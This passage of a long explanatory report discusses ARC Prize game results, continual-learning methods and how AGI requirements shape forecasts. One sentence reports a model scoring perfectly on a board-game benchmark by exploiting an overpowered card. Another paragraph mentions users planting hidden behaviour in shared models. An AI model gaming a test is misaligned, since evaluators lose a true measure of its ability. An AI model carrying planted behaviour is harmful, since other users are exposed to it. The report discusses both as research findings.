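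Marcus, who had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now creates and uses them. He has a point, because Astra's notes are full of the kind of objects, coordinates and rules that Sutton advised researchers not to build into AI systems.

There is more evidence that explicit rules help. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, present a harness called Schema that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 38% when it merely kept its reasoning. (The procedure replayed games with scores below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which must have helped somewhat.)

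But the same facts count against the claim that developers have to build the structure in. In July people had to make Sol write explicit rules, but in September Astra invented its own notation unprompted. If ordinary training produced this habit, then, as Sutton would expect, symbolic models may be very useful, perhaps even necessary in practice, without developers having to build them in.

Marcus could reply with a complaint he already makes, that nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra works. If OpenAI deliberately trained it to write symbolic models, people supplied part of the structure after all. It is also unclear how much Astra relied on the shorthand, since its hidden reasoning was available too. On the present evidence, though, Marcus seems to have been right about what a capable system would do, but wrong if he thought engineers would have to add a separate symbolic component for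 it to do so.

A program with hand-built structure and no neural network can solve some puzzles with little computation. The solver in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by built-in detectors for basic patterns. It scored 13.33% on public version 2 puzzles, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, the pair scored 31.53%. The symbolic part therefore added something, but systems built on language models later scored almost three times as much.

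### The December competition

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition in which systems must work offline on limited hardware, so entrants can't send the puzzles to Astra. In the 2026 results, announced on 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen won the version 2 contest with 91.25% on hidden puzzles. The best score a year earlier was 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A team called Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56%.

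*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. To play the games, the entry used a freely available language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The system tried a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it could consult later. The test games did not change the model's weights, and the system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

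So a system can learn an unfamiliar game quite well using only its context and a folder of files, even without the largest models. But Frieder credits this success to many separate design and training choices, all made by people who knew what kind of test was coming. Models without this preparation often did very badly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored at most 5.8%. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its main leaderboard because their scores partly reflect the work of the people who prepared them. It is hard to be certain that no commercial developer trained its models on similar games, especially given what ARC Prize suspects about versions 1 and 2.

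### From small games to larger ones

When ARC Prize released its human data, before Astra, it wrote "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra has since matched people by that measure, but ARC Prize still says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. It had said when it launched the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, which is a defence against any charge that it changed its standard after Astra's result. Its definition of AGI covers *any* skill that a human can acquire, and small puzzle games are a narrow sample of those skills.

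These games are also more forgiving than many unfamiliar tasks. The game waits while the player thinks, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The player can undo mistakes or restart the level, and the game makes it clear when a level is over. The designers also taught the player indirectly by ordering the levels from easy to hard. The guest with the unfamiliar shower had none of this help and could not undo a scald. Marcus expects models to have many more problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and to do best where a computer can check the answer.

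Commercial video games are richer, and models have had some success with them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only what it could see on the screen, but that game is more than twenty years old and people have written many guides to it. Slay the Spire 2, a card game, is a better example because it came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, showed Sol beating one of its randomised daily challenges. However, the game is a sequel, so much of what the model had read about the first game would apply. One win is also little evidence of how often the model would win or how much practice it would need.

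Sol beat these commercial games but scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's much simpler ones. OpenAI blames the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning. That explains part of the difference, but Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games when it kept its reasoning. The rest may be because the commercial games were more familiar, a problem ARC Prize designed its unfamiliar games to avoid.

Near-perfect scores on ARC Prize's games don't carry over to messier problems. ACED is a harder test of the same ability because results vary from one batch to the next and experiments are scarce. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all the games, failed more than half the time on ACED, and keeping its full history helped it less there.

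Nobody has an equally clear count of how much practice a machine needs to learn a real job. A good test would put a model and a newly hired bookkeeper into the same unfamiliar office, with the same access to colleagues, and record how many mistakes each made before the owner could stop checking their work. Most benchmarks of office work instead score separate tasks with written instructions, so a model can do well on them without improving between the first task and the last.

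## Whether a system must keep learning after training

In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the ability to improve on the job matters more than raw intelligence in making people useful at work, and that language models lack it. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, and rewording their instructions never produced the steady improvement he saw in his human editors.

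The models did adapt within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions became good after he rewrote them. By the next session the model had lost that improvement. Patel doubted that notes could make up for the loss, and compared them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a mistake and giving the next beginner written instructions about what went wrong. However good the instructions became, no beginner could play Charlie Parker just from reading them. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

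Patel treats continual learning as a requirement in practice. His saxophone example makes the case look stronger than it is, because playing the instrument depends on trained lips and fingers. By contrast, much of what a bookkeeper learns in a year, such as which clients pay late, would fit on a page. His argument is strongest for skills that take practice and are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of which clips will appeal to an audience.

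### Why developers don't simply update the weights

A developer could keep training a model on each day's work, but the same weights support many abilities, so a change that improves one can damage others. This is called catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

A toy network with two inputs and two weights can show how it happens. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results.

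1. On an old task, the inputs are (1, 1) and the answer should be 2. Both weights are 1, so the network gives 1 + 1 = 2.
2. On a new task, the inputs are (1, 0) and the answer should be 3. The network gives 1.
3. Training on the new task raises the first weight to 3. The second weight stays at 1, because its input is 0 and changing it would make no difference.
4. The network now gets the new task right, but on the old one it gives 3 + 1 = 4.

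Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks. Training did not find these weights because nothing in the new data favoured changing the second one. Mixing some old examples into the new data would fix this. Developers do this, but they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, works without the old data. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the old task, so that training minimises

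L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

- θ stands for all the weights, and θᵢ for one of them.
- L_new(θ) is the error on the new task.
- aᵢ is the value that weight *i* had after the old task.
- Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how much the network's predictions on the old task change when weight *i* moves a little.
- λ sets how much protecting the old task counts against learning the new one.
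- Σᵢ means "add up over all the weights".

In the toy network, both weights matter equally to the old task, so both F values are 1. If λ = 1 and the error is half the squared difference, training stops when the first weight is 2 and the second is still 1. The network gives 2 instead of 3 on the new task, and 3 instead of 2 on the old one, so it has both forgotten and learned half as much as before. The method does better when the new task can use weights that have little effect on the old one. But the penalty is calculated separately for each weight, so it doesn't fall when lowering one weight makes up for raising another.

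A network can also lose its plasticity, meaning it gets worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. With ordinary training, accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th. This happens partly because many units stop responding to any input, which leaves fewer that can learn.

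Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the network's output and occasionally resets a very small share of the least useful ones. A reset unit gets random incoming weights, so it may detect something new. Its outgoing weights are set to zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The method won't reset it again until it has had time to become useful.

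Sutton's big world hypothesis implies that learning should never stop. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. He may be right, but the published experiments were mainly about plasticity, in networks far smaller than an LLM. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, thinks the field focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems.

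### Longer contexts and better notes

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel on his blog, Interconnects, that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that nobody gives a model the information a colleague would have after six months. Lambert had never done so himself, although by one estimate his whole blog came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing model's context. He expected larger contexts, better memory features and more computation to produce systems that look "indistinguishable from continual learning", even though they wouldn't learn as people do.

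Keeping the whole history in the context loses nothing, but it takes a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel calculates how much memory Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, would need. Each token of context takes up 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. By contrast, the weights take up only 0.075 bits for each token the model was trained on. Newer designs store contexts more compactly, and Patel doesn't think the architecture is the main obstacle.

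Notes and summaries need far fewer resources, but they require choosing what to include. Patel found that Claude Code, a programming tool, would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. A retrieval system avoids some of these omissions by storing far more than the context can hold and looking up what seems relevant, though it can look up the wrong thing. *When Memories Get Good* points out that developers can train models to write and use memories by reinforcement learning, for example by scoring a note on how well a later session goes with its help.

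*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on six kinds of work. In one, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names and prices that are sometimes in cents and sometimes in dollars. The model can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the table names change, so part of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

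To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with and without its earlier experience. The gain is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. These were the average gains for two of the models:

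| What the system keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| History that a coding tool summarises when it gets long | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| The model's own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Extracted facts, looked up when relevant (Mem0) | – | 20.2% |
| A "playbook" updated after each problem (ACE) | – | 8.6% |

Keeping the whole history worked at least as well as almost any cleverer method, and the playbook cost more than three times as much. The margins of error are wide, so the small differences in the table mean little, but GPT-5.4 clearly did worse with its own notes than with the whole history. Systems commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and sticking to it despite feedback. On a task about disease studies, even the best system learned almost nothing, and spurious correlations seem to have misled all the systems.

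These results support Patel's view of the models of early 2026, but newer models are better at learning from notes. The research group Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model normally plays ten times and carries over only its notes and automatic summaries. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two games.

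In July 2026 Epoch AI found almost no sign that models improved with repeated play. An outside audit found that the models' notes were contradictory and full of irrelevant anecdotes. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models reached two or three more. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports a further improvement with Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

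The comparison with people is rough. Only 13 people completed the test, and Epoch AI measured their improvement from their first two games, which they knew wouldn't count. This may have exaggerated how much people learned, in which case the models are closer to people than they appear. Still, within months, models went from learning nearly nothing to learning almost as much as people, without any change to their weights between games. This is the best evidence so far for Lambert's view.

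The game may also reward lessons that are easy to write down. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI, which has since banned the card. A trick like that fits in one line of notes. No comparable test has measured whether notes can pass on an editor's judgement, which can't be written down so briefly.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, covers 134 longer tasks, including scientific, software and professional work. Each task lasts at least 12 hours and gives the agent plenty of feedback. Agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months. But a 12-hour task is much shorter than a year in one job, and many jobs provide much less feedback.

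### Training a model for each user or job

A firm can also change a model's weights to suit its own work. The cheapest common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a layer has a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition can be the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. But such a small addition can't teach a model a very different skill, and somebody has to collect suitable training examples.

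One reply to Patel is that firms could specialise models in stages. A developer could train a general model for legal work, then for one country's law, then for one law firm and finally for a department within it. Longer contexts and retrieval would only have to supply what the training had not covered. On this view, firms rarely do this now because the next general model soon overtakes a specialised one, but they would have more reason to do it if progress slowed.

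Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives an example that counts against this. A biologist said part of her job was judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thought the reply missed what makes the biologist valuable, which is that nobody has to set up a new training process for the way her laboratory prepares slides, and then another for her next small task.

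Both could be right, depending on what AGI has to do. Repeated specialisation could work well where thousands of people do similar jobs, and that might be enough to meet a definition of AGI based on most economically valuable work. It would work less well for a system that is supposed to learn any job as easily as a person does.

In response to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could do something similar. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but he regards these as differences of degree. He also thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet made this easy.

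Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive to run. Hardware runs a large model efficiently only when it serves many requests with the same weights at once. Patel (2026) estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests, and that a single user with a personal copy could get less than a hundredth of the normal efficiency. LoRA avoids most of this cost because customers share the original weights. If full updates prove necessary, large companies will be able to afford them long before small ones.

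### Models that write their own training material

Fine-tuning depends on good examples, which a model might be able to produce itself. Zweiger and colleagues at MIT tested this in 2025 with a method called SEAL ("self-adapting language models"). The model reads a passage and writes study material about it, such as a list of its implications. A program then trains the model on this material and tests it on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write the kinds of study material that led to better answers.

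Training on the passage alone gave a score of about 33%, while SEAL reached 47%, slightly better than training on material from the much larger GPT-4.1. But as the model took in more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, so SEAL improves the training material without solving forgetting.

It also needs a set of questions to find out which study material worked. Asawa and colleagues point out that tests of methods like this generally provide training and test sets, so they don't measure whether a system gets better over a series of related jobs. A bookkeeper has to notice on her own that a certain supplier's invoices are often wrong, without being given questions that test her on it.

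### Architectures that learn at several speeds

The human brain seems to reduce forgetting by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, which keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. Some researchers at Google have tried to give neural networks a similar arrangement. Their Titans design adds a small memory network whose weights change during use when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, which Behrouz and colleagues published in November 2025, extends this idea to many layers of weights that change at different rates, with the fast ones taking in new information while the slow ones preserve what the model already knew.

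Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard models on several benchmarks. But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the design probably only makes a model "forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the data, and when several parts of a system are learning at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Behrouz himself doubted that the method would be enough.

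Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic, saying in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither man described the evidence in the remarks Transformer reports, and both work for a company that benefits from optimism about AI. But earlier obstacles turned out to be smaller than they looked. Patel himself lists general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning among the abilities that people once thought would be enough for AGI and that models now have.

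How well the two predictions have held up depends on what counts as a solution. The progress on Earthborne Rangers supports Amodei if notes count, but there has been much less progress on solutions that change the model's weights.

### Returning experience to a shared model

The systems that laboratories had released by December 2026 mostly store experience outside their weights. ChatGPT and Claude can save information about a user and refer to it later, and coding tools summarise long sessions. Google does let customers fine-tune Gemini with LoRA. In his August 2026 predictions, Patel still described models that really learn from use as a future development, and no leading laboratory appears to have released a general model that updates its weights from each customer's work.

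Cursor Tab, a narrower product that suggests edits to programmers, does learn from use. It keeps updating its weights according to which suggestions people accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, which provides plenty of data, but it learns one set of weights from all users together. A single office would produce far too little data to train a model this way.

A method called on-policy self-distillation might get more out of a single session. Suppose a model has spent a week with a bookkeeper who has corrected many of its mistakes. The developer would then:

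1. treat the model with the week's history in its context as the teacher
2. treat the same model without the history as the student
3. have the student attempt some of the office's tasks
4. compare, at each token, the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to what might come next
5. adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's

The student learns only what changes its behaviour on those tasks, rather than memorising the history. It also gets guidance at every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning may give only one score for the whole attempt. But it can't learn anything that the teacher failed to pick up from the context. Once the student makes a serious mistake, the teacher's guidance on the rest of that attempt is also less useful.

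If this worked for one session, a developer could combine lessons from many customers in one shared model. Patel thinks this could be extremely powerful, because a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. But he expects the benefits to diminish, since the millionth copy of an AI consultant will probably learn little that the others missed. In December 2025 he predicted that laboratories would release an early version of continual learning within a year, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

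Shared learning has its own risks. A malicious user could try to plant a hidden behaviour that spreads to other users, and one client's private information could appear in another's answers. The computer scientist Yejin Choi also points out that safety tests may stop being valid if a model keeps changing after passing them.

### Work that nobody can rehearse

In his 2026 essay, Patel acknowledges a serious argument against his view. Training is extremely inefficient, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well a model learns within a session, and this keeps improving. If six months of work at a firm could fit in a model's context window, its weights might never need to change.

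Patel answers that current training works best on "grindable" tasks, meaning a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Programming is grindable because a developer can copy a software project as often as necessary. Shopping on Amazon is not, even though it's easy to check whether the right item arrived, because Amazon would block a thousand bots trying out its checkout. He thinks this is an underrated reason models improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. Developers can build copies of popular websites for models to practice on, and he expects AI to get good at building them.

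But nobody can build a copy of a court case or an election. It may take years to find out whether a decision was right, and nobody can go back and try the alternative. Patel concludes that a machine can master such work only by learning a lot from a little real experience. More speculatively, he suggests that a model could build a simulation of its job and practise there, which he calls dreaming. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, did this with Atari games. After two hours of play on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human beginner, but it played dozens of imagined games for every real step. Simulating an office well enough to learn from would be much harder.

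One of Patel's examples is Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate campaign. Like a model, Johnson couldn't practise that election a thousand times, so he had to rely on what he had learned from other campaigns and from people who knew Texas. A model can read about far more campaigns than he ever saw. Patel's argument therefore depends on whether the general skills models learn by practising repeatable tasks carry over to work like this. He calls that an open question.

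ARC Prize's games suggest that they carry over to small unfamiliar problems, at least when a model can keep its full reasoning. The evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own office, though this doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from a failure to learn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. But eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still said that models are less productive at work because of the learning abilities they lack.

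## How a requirement changes a forecast

Patel's two statements are consistent if he expects someone to supply the missing learning abilities by 2030. Most forecasts of AGI include a judgement like this, often unstated. Forecasters have to decide which abilities AGI needs and when each will arrive, so two people can agree about every trend in AI and still give dates many years apart.

### Two questions on Metaculus

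A forecasting platform has to write down its requirements so that people can tell when a question is settled. Metaculus, which combines probabilities from members of the public, has run two questions on AGI since 2020. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Manifold, a play-money betting site, has a copy of the harder question under the same title, with the rules in full. Each question has four criteria, and a single unified system has to meet all of them.

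| Question | Criterion | What it mainly stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot competition | Conversation and common sense |
| | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Common sense |
| | Beat 75% of students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Reasoning with little preparation |
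| | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Learning from limited experience |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Common sense under pressure |
| | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, given suitable robot hardware | Physical skill and understanding |
| | Answer 75% of exam questions in every subject and 90% on average | Knowledge |
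| | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Reasoning |

Of the three abilities, common sense gets the most attention in these two questions. Causal reasoning has no criterion of its own, and neither question requires a system to keep learning after release or to do a job that lasts for weeks. Strangely, the only direct test of learning, the game Montezuma's Revenge, is in the easier question. The game was very hard for programs like DQN because the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything. But the criterion limits how much a system can play and not how much it can read, so a language model may have read dozens of walkthroughs. In Chollet's terms, the criterion restricts experience but not priors.

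In readings from the second half of 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The robotics requirement probably accounts for much of the three-year gap. The exam and programming criteria are now old benchmarks, so the likely obstacles are the model car and the long Turing test. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics is lagging, so this definition could be harder to meet than building an AI that does remote work, which makes the question too strict for someone who cares about office work. It also notes that a system could meet all four criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs, since none of them covers long projects or original scientific ideas.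 That omission makes the question too lenient for someone who cares about research.

The two dates have also moved by very different amounts. In late October 2025, Anthony's question page showed medians of October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, the harder question. Over the following year, the date for general AI moved about two and a half years earlier. The date for weakly general AI ended up nearly where it started, although a Metaculus reading from earlier in 2026 had put it as late as June 2028.

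Oddly, such rapid progress made little difference to the easier question. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick wrote that models had already met three of the question's four criteria, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). This was too generous, because he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires one system to do everything. GPT-4 scored only 87.5% on WinoGrande, so GPT-3 is a doubtful choice for the Winograd criterion, and outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in GPT-4's training data. It's also unclear whether any model has met the Turing test criterion. Metaculus's administrators interpret it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argued in 2023 that this makes it the hardest of the four.

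Learning the game may not be the obstacle. In late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected AI to learn it in under 30 minutes by April 2026. Only 62 people had made forecasts, and the two questions may not require the same standard of play. Still, if people expected a machine to learn the game in half an hour by the spring, a limit of 100 hours can't explain why the other forecast was late 2027. Some of the wait may be for somebody to put one system through all four tests, since companies earn little by proving that their latest model can play a game from 1984.

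Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that the harder question is too weak at 76%. The market's creator worried that a rigid system, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might still qualify. Adding an autonomous learning requirement to the question would address this and presumably make the forecast date later.

These questions at least have scoring rules, which some forecasts lack. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, included "AGI 2027" among its forecasts in October 2026. Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report gave no definition, so it is hard to see how anyone will score the forecast. The report had scored its previous forecasts strictly, counting one with several conditions as correct only if all of them came true.

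### What surveys of experts found

The wording of a requirement can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, some AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated the same for every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives the median dates as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

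An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast dates should therefore be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. The occupation version also had people think about particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon, and full automation is harder to imagine with a specific job in mind than in the abstract.

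These figures are out of date, because researchers gave them before models could reason at length or work as agents. The dates were also already unstable. A year earlier the medians had been 2060 and 2164, so the date for occupations moved by 48 years even though the wording hadn't changed. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

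In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. A researcher could think the design needs something more and still expect someone to add it next year. The result therefore doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far off. It is also unclear what the respondents would now count as a current approach. A model that learns a board game from its own notes has the same basic architecture as the models of early 2025, but people may differ over whether its abilities came from scaling.

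A newer survey defined AGI much more carefully. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. It counts a commercially available system as AGI only if the system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on other questions, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

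The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. A rough method is to multiply the median chance that it does by the median chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if the chance rises in a straight line between the survey's figures.

That is more than 25 years later than the Metaculus median for general AI, from the same year. The definition explains only part of the difference. Under "every occupation", the result depends on the occupation the machine does worst, much as it depended on the minimum in the averaging problem, and the Metaculus question has no condition on cost. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its earlier survey gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every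 cognitive task, which is also a demanding standard. The people who answer such surveys choose to take part, and many follow AI closely.

People also give very different dates for the same criteria. In 2022, 33 superforecasters considered Metaculus's definition of general AI, and 80,000 Hours gives their median estimate as a 25% chance by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the field as a whole. Definitions cause some of the disagreement, but people in the same organisation who look at the same data often still disagree.

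### Working out the effect of a requirement

Suppose AGI might need three abilities, whose chances of arriving by a given year are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The third could be continual learning. If AGI needs all three, it arrives when the last of them does, so the chance of AGI by that year is the chance that all three have arrived by then.

That chance depends on how the abilities are related. If they are independent, then out of 100 possible futures, the first ability arrives in 90, the second also arrives in 80% of those (72), and the third in half of those (36). The chance of AGI is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. But the abilities might be linked, perhaps because all of them depend on computing power. If all 50 futures that contain the hardest ability also contain the other two, the chance is 0.5.

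If AGI doesn't need the third ability, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 when the abilities are independent. A forecaster who is 60% confident that it is needed should combine the two cases:

0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.504, or about 0.50.

| | Independent | Rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Third not needed | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 60% confident that the third is needed | 0.50 | 0.62 |

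So two people could agree on all three chances, and that the abilities are independent, yet one would think AGI twice as likely as the other. Evidence about whether the requirement is real can also change the forecast more than evidence of progress towards meeting it. In the independent case, raising the third ability's chance from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the combined forecast from 0.50 to about 0.55. Lowering confidence in the requirement from 60% to 30% instead increases the forecast to about 0.61.

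A 60% weight on continual learning only makes sense if it is a requirement in practice. Someone can be 60% sure that a bookkeeping system needs continual learning, because whether it does is a fact about the world. The weight is 1 if continual learning is part of what "AGI" means, and 0 if it is neither part of the meaning nor important in practice. A forecaster who gives 60% to one definition and 40% to another gets a number that isn't the probability of any particular event. It would be better to publish a separate forecast for each definition.

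A design requirement changes the chance that an ability arrives by the given year, not the chance that AGI needs it. If continual learning needs a new invention, its chance of arriving in time may fall from 0.5 to, say, 0.3. If all three abilities are needed and arrive independently, the chance of AGI would then fall from 0.36 to about 0.22. The AAAI survey bears on the chance of arrival, not on the 60%.

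### Long lists and forgotten requirements

Multiplying chances becomes more error-prone as the list of requirements gets longer. Suppose a forecaster names ten necessary steps and gives each a 90% chance by 2035. The chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the steps are independent, but 90% if they all succeed or fail together. The steps towards AGI share so many causes, including money, computing power and training methods, that the figure assuming independence is almost certainly too low.

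A forecaster should estimate the probability of each step *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. If AI has acquired nine of the ten abilities by 2035, research has probably gone well, so the tenth is more likely than it looked at the start. If the first step has a 90% chance and each later one has a 98% chance given the steps before it, the total is 0.9 × 0.98⁹, or about 75%. The estimate is higher than the earlier 35% because the forecaster no longer counts the same doubt ten times, not because anything about AI has changed.

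Long lists of requirements also tend to describe only one route to general intelligence. A forecaster might list "a way to update weights without forgetting" as a step and give it a low probability, even though good enough notes would serve the same purpose. The step should be "some way to learn from a year of work", which is more likely because it can happen in several ways.

Overlooking a requirement, by contrast, makes a forecast too early. Anyone who had treated passing the Winograd test as the last step before AGI would have announced AGI in 2019, though the programs that passed lacked much of what people mean by common sense. Patel lists other abilities that people once thought would be enough for AGI, such as reasoning and learning from a few examples. Each seemed like the final obstacle partly because nobody could yet see what else was needed.

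A forecaster can allow for requirements that nobody has thought of. Suppose the known requirements have a 72% chance of being met by some year, but there is a 30% chance that the list is missing something important. Suppose also that, if something is missing, the chance of AGI by that year is only 20%. The forecast then falls from 72% to 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.20, or about 56%. These numbers are guesses, but a forecaster who leaves out the correction is assuming that the list is complete.

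The two biases don't reliably cancel out. Someone who looks closely at one job will think of many steps and tend to forecast a late date, while someone who looks mainly at benchmark graphs will see few steps and tend to forecast an early one. This may partly explain why people who share an office can disagree so much.

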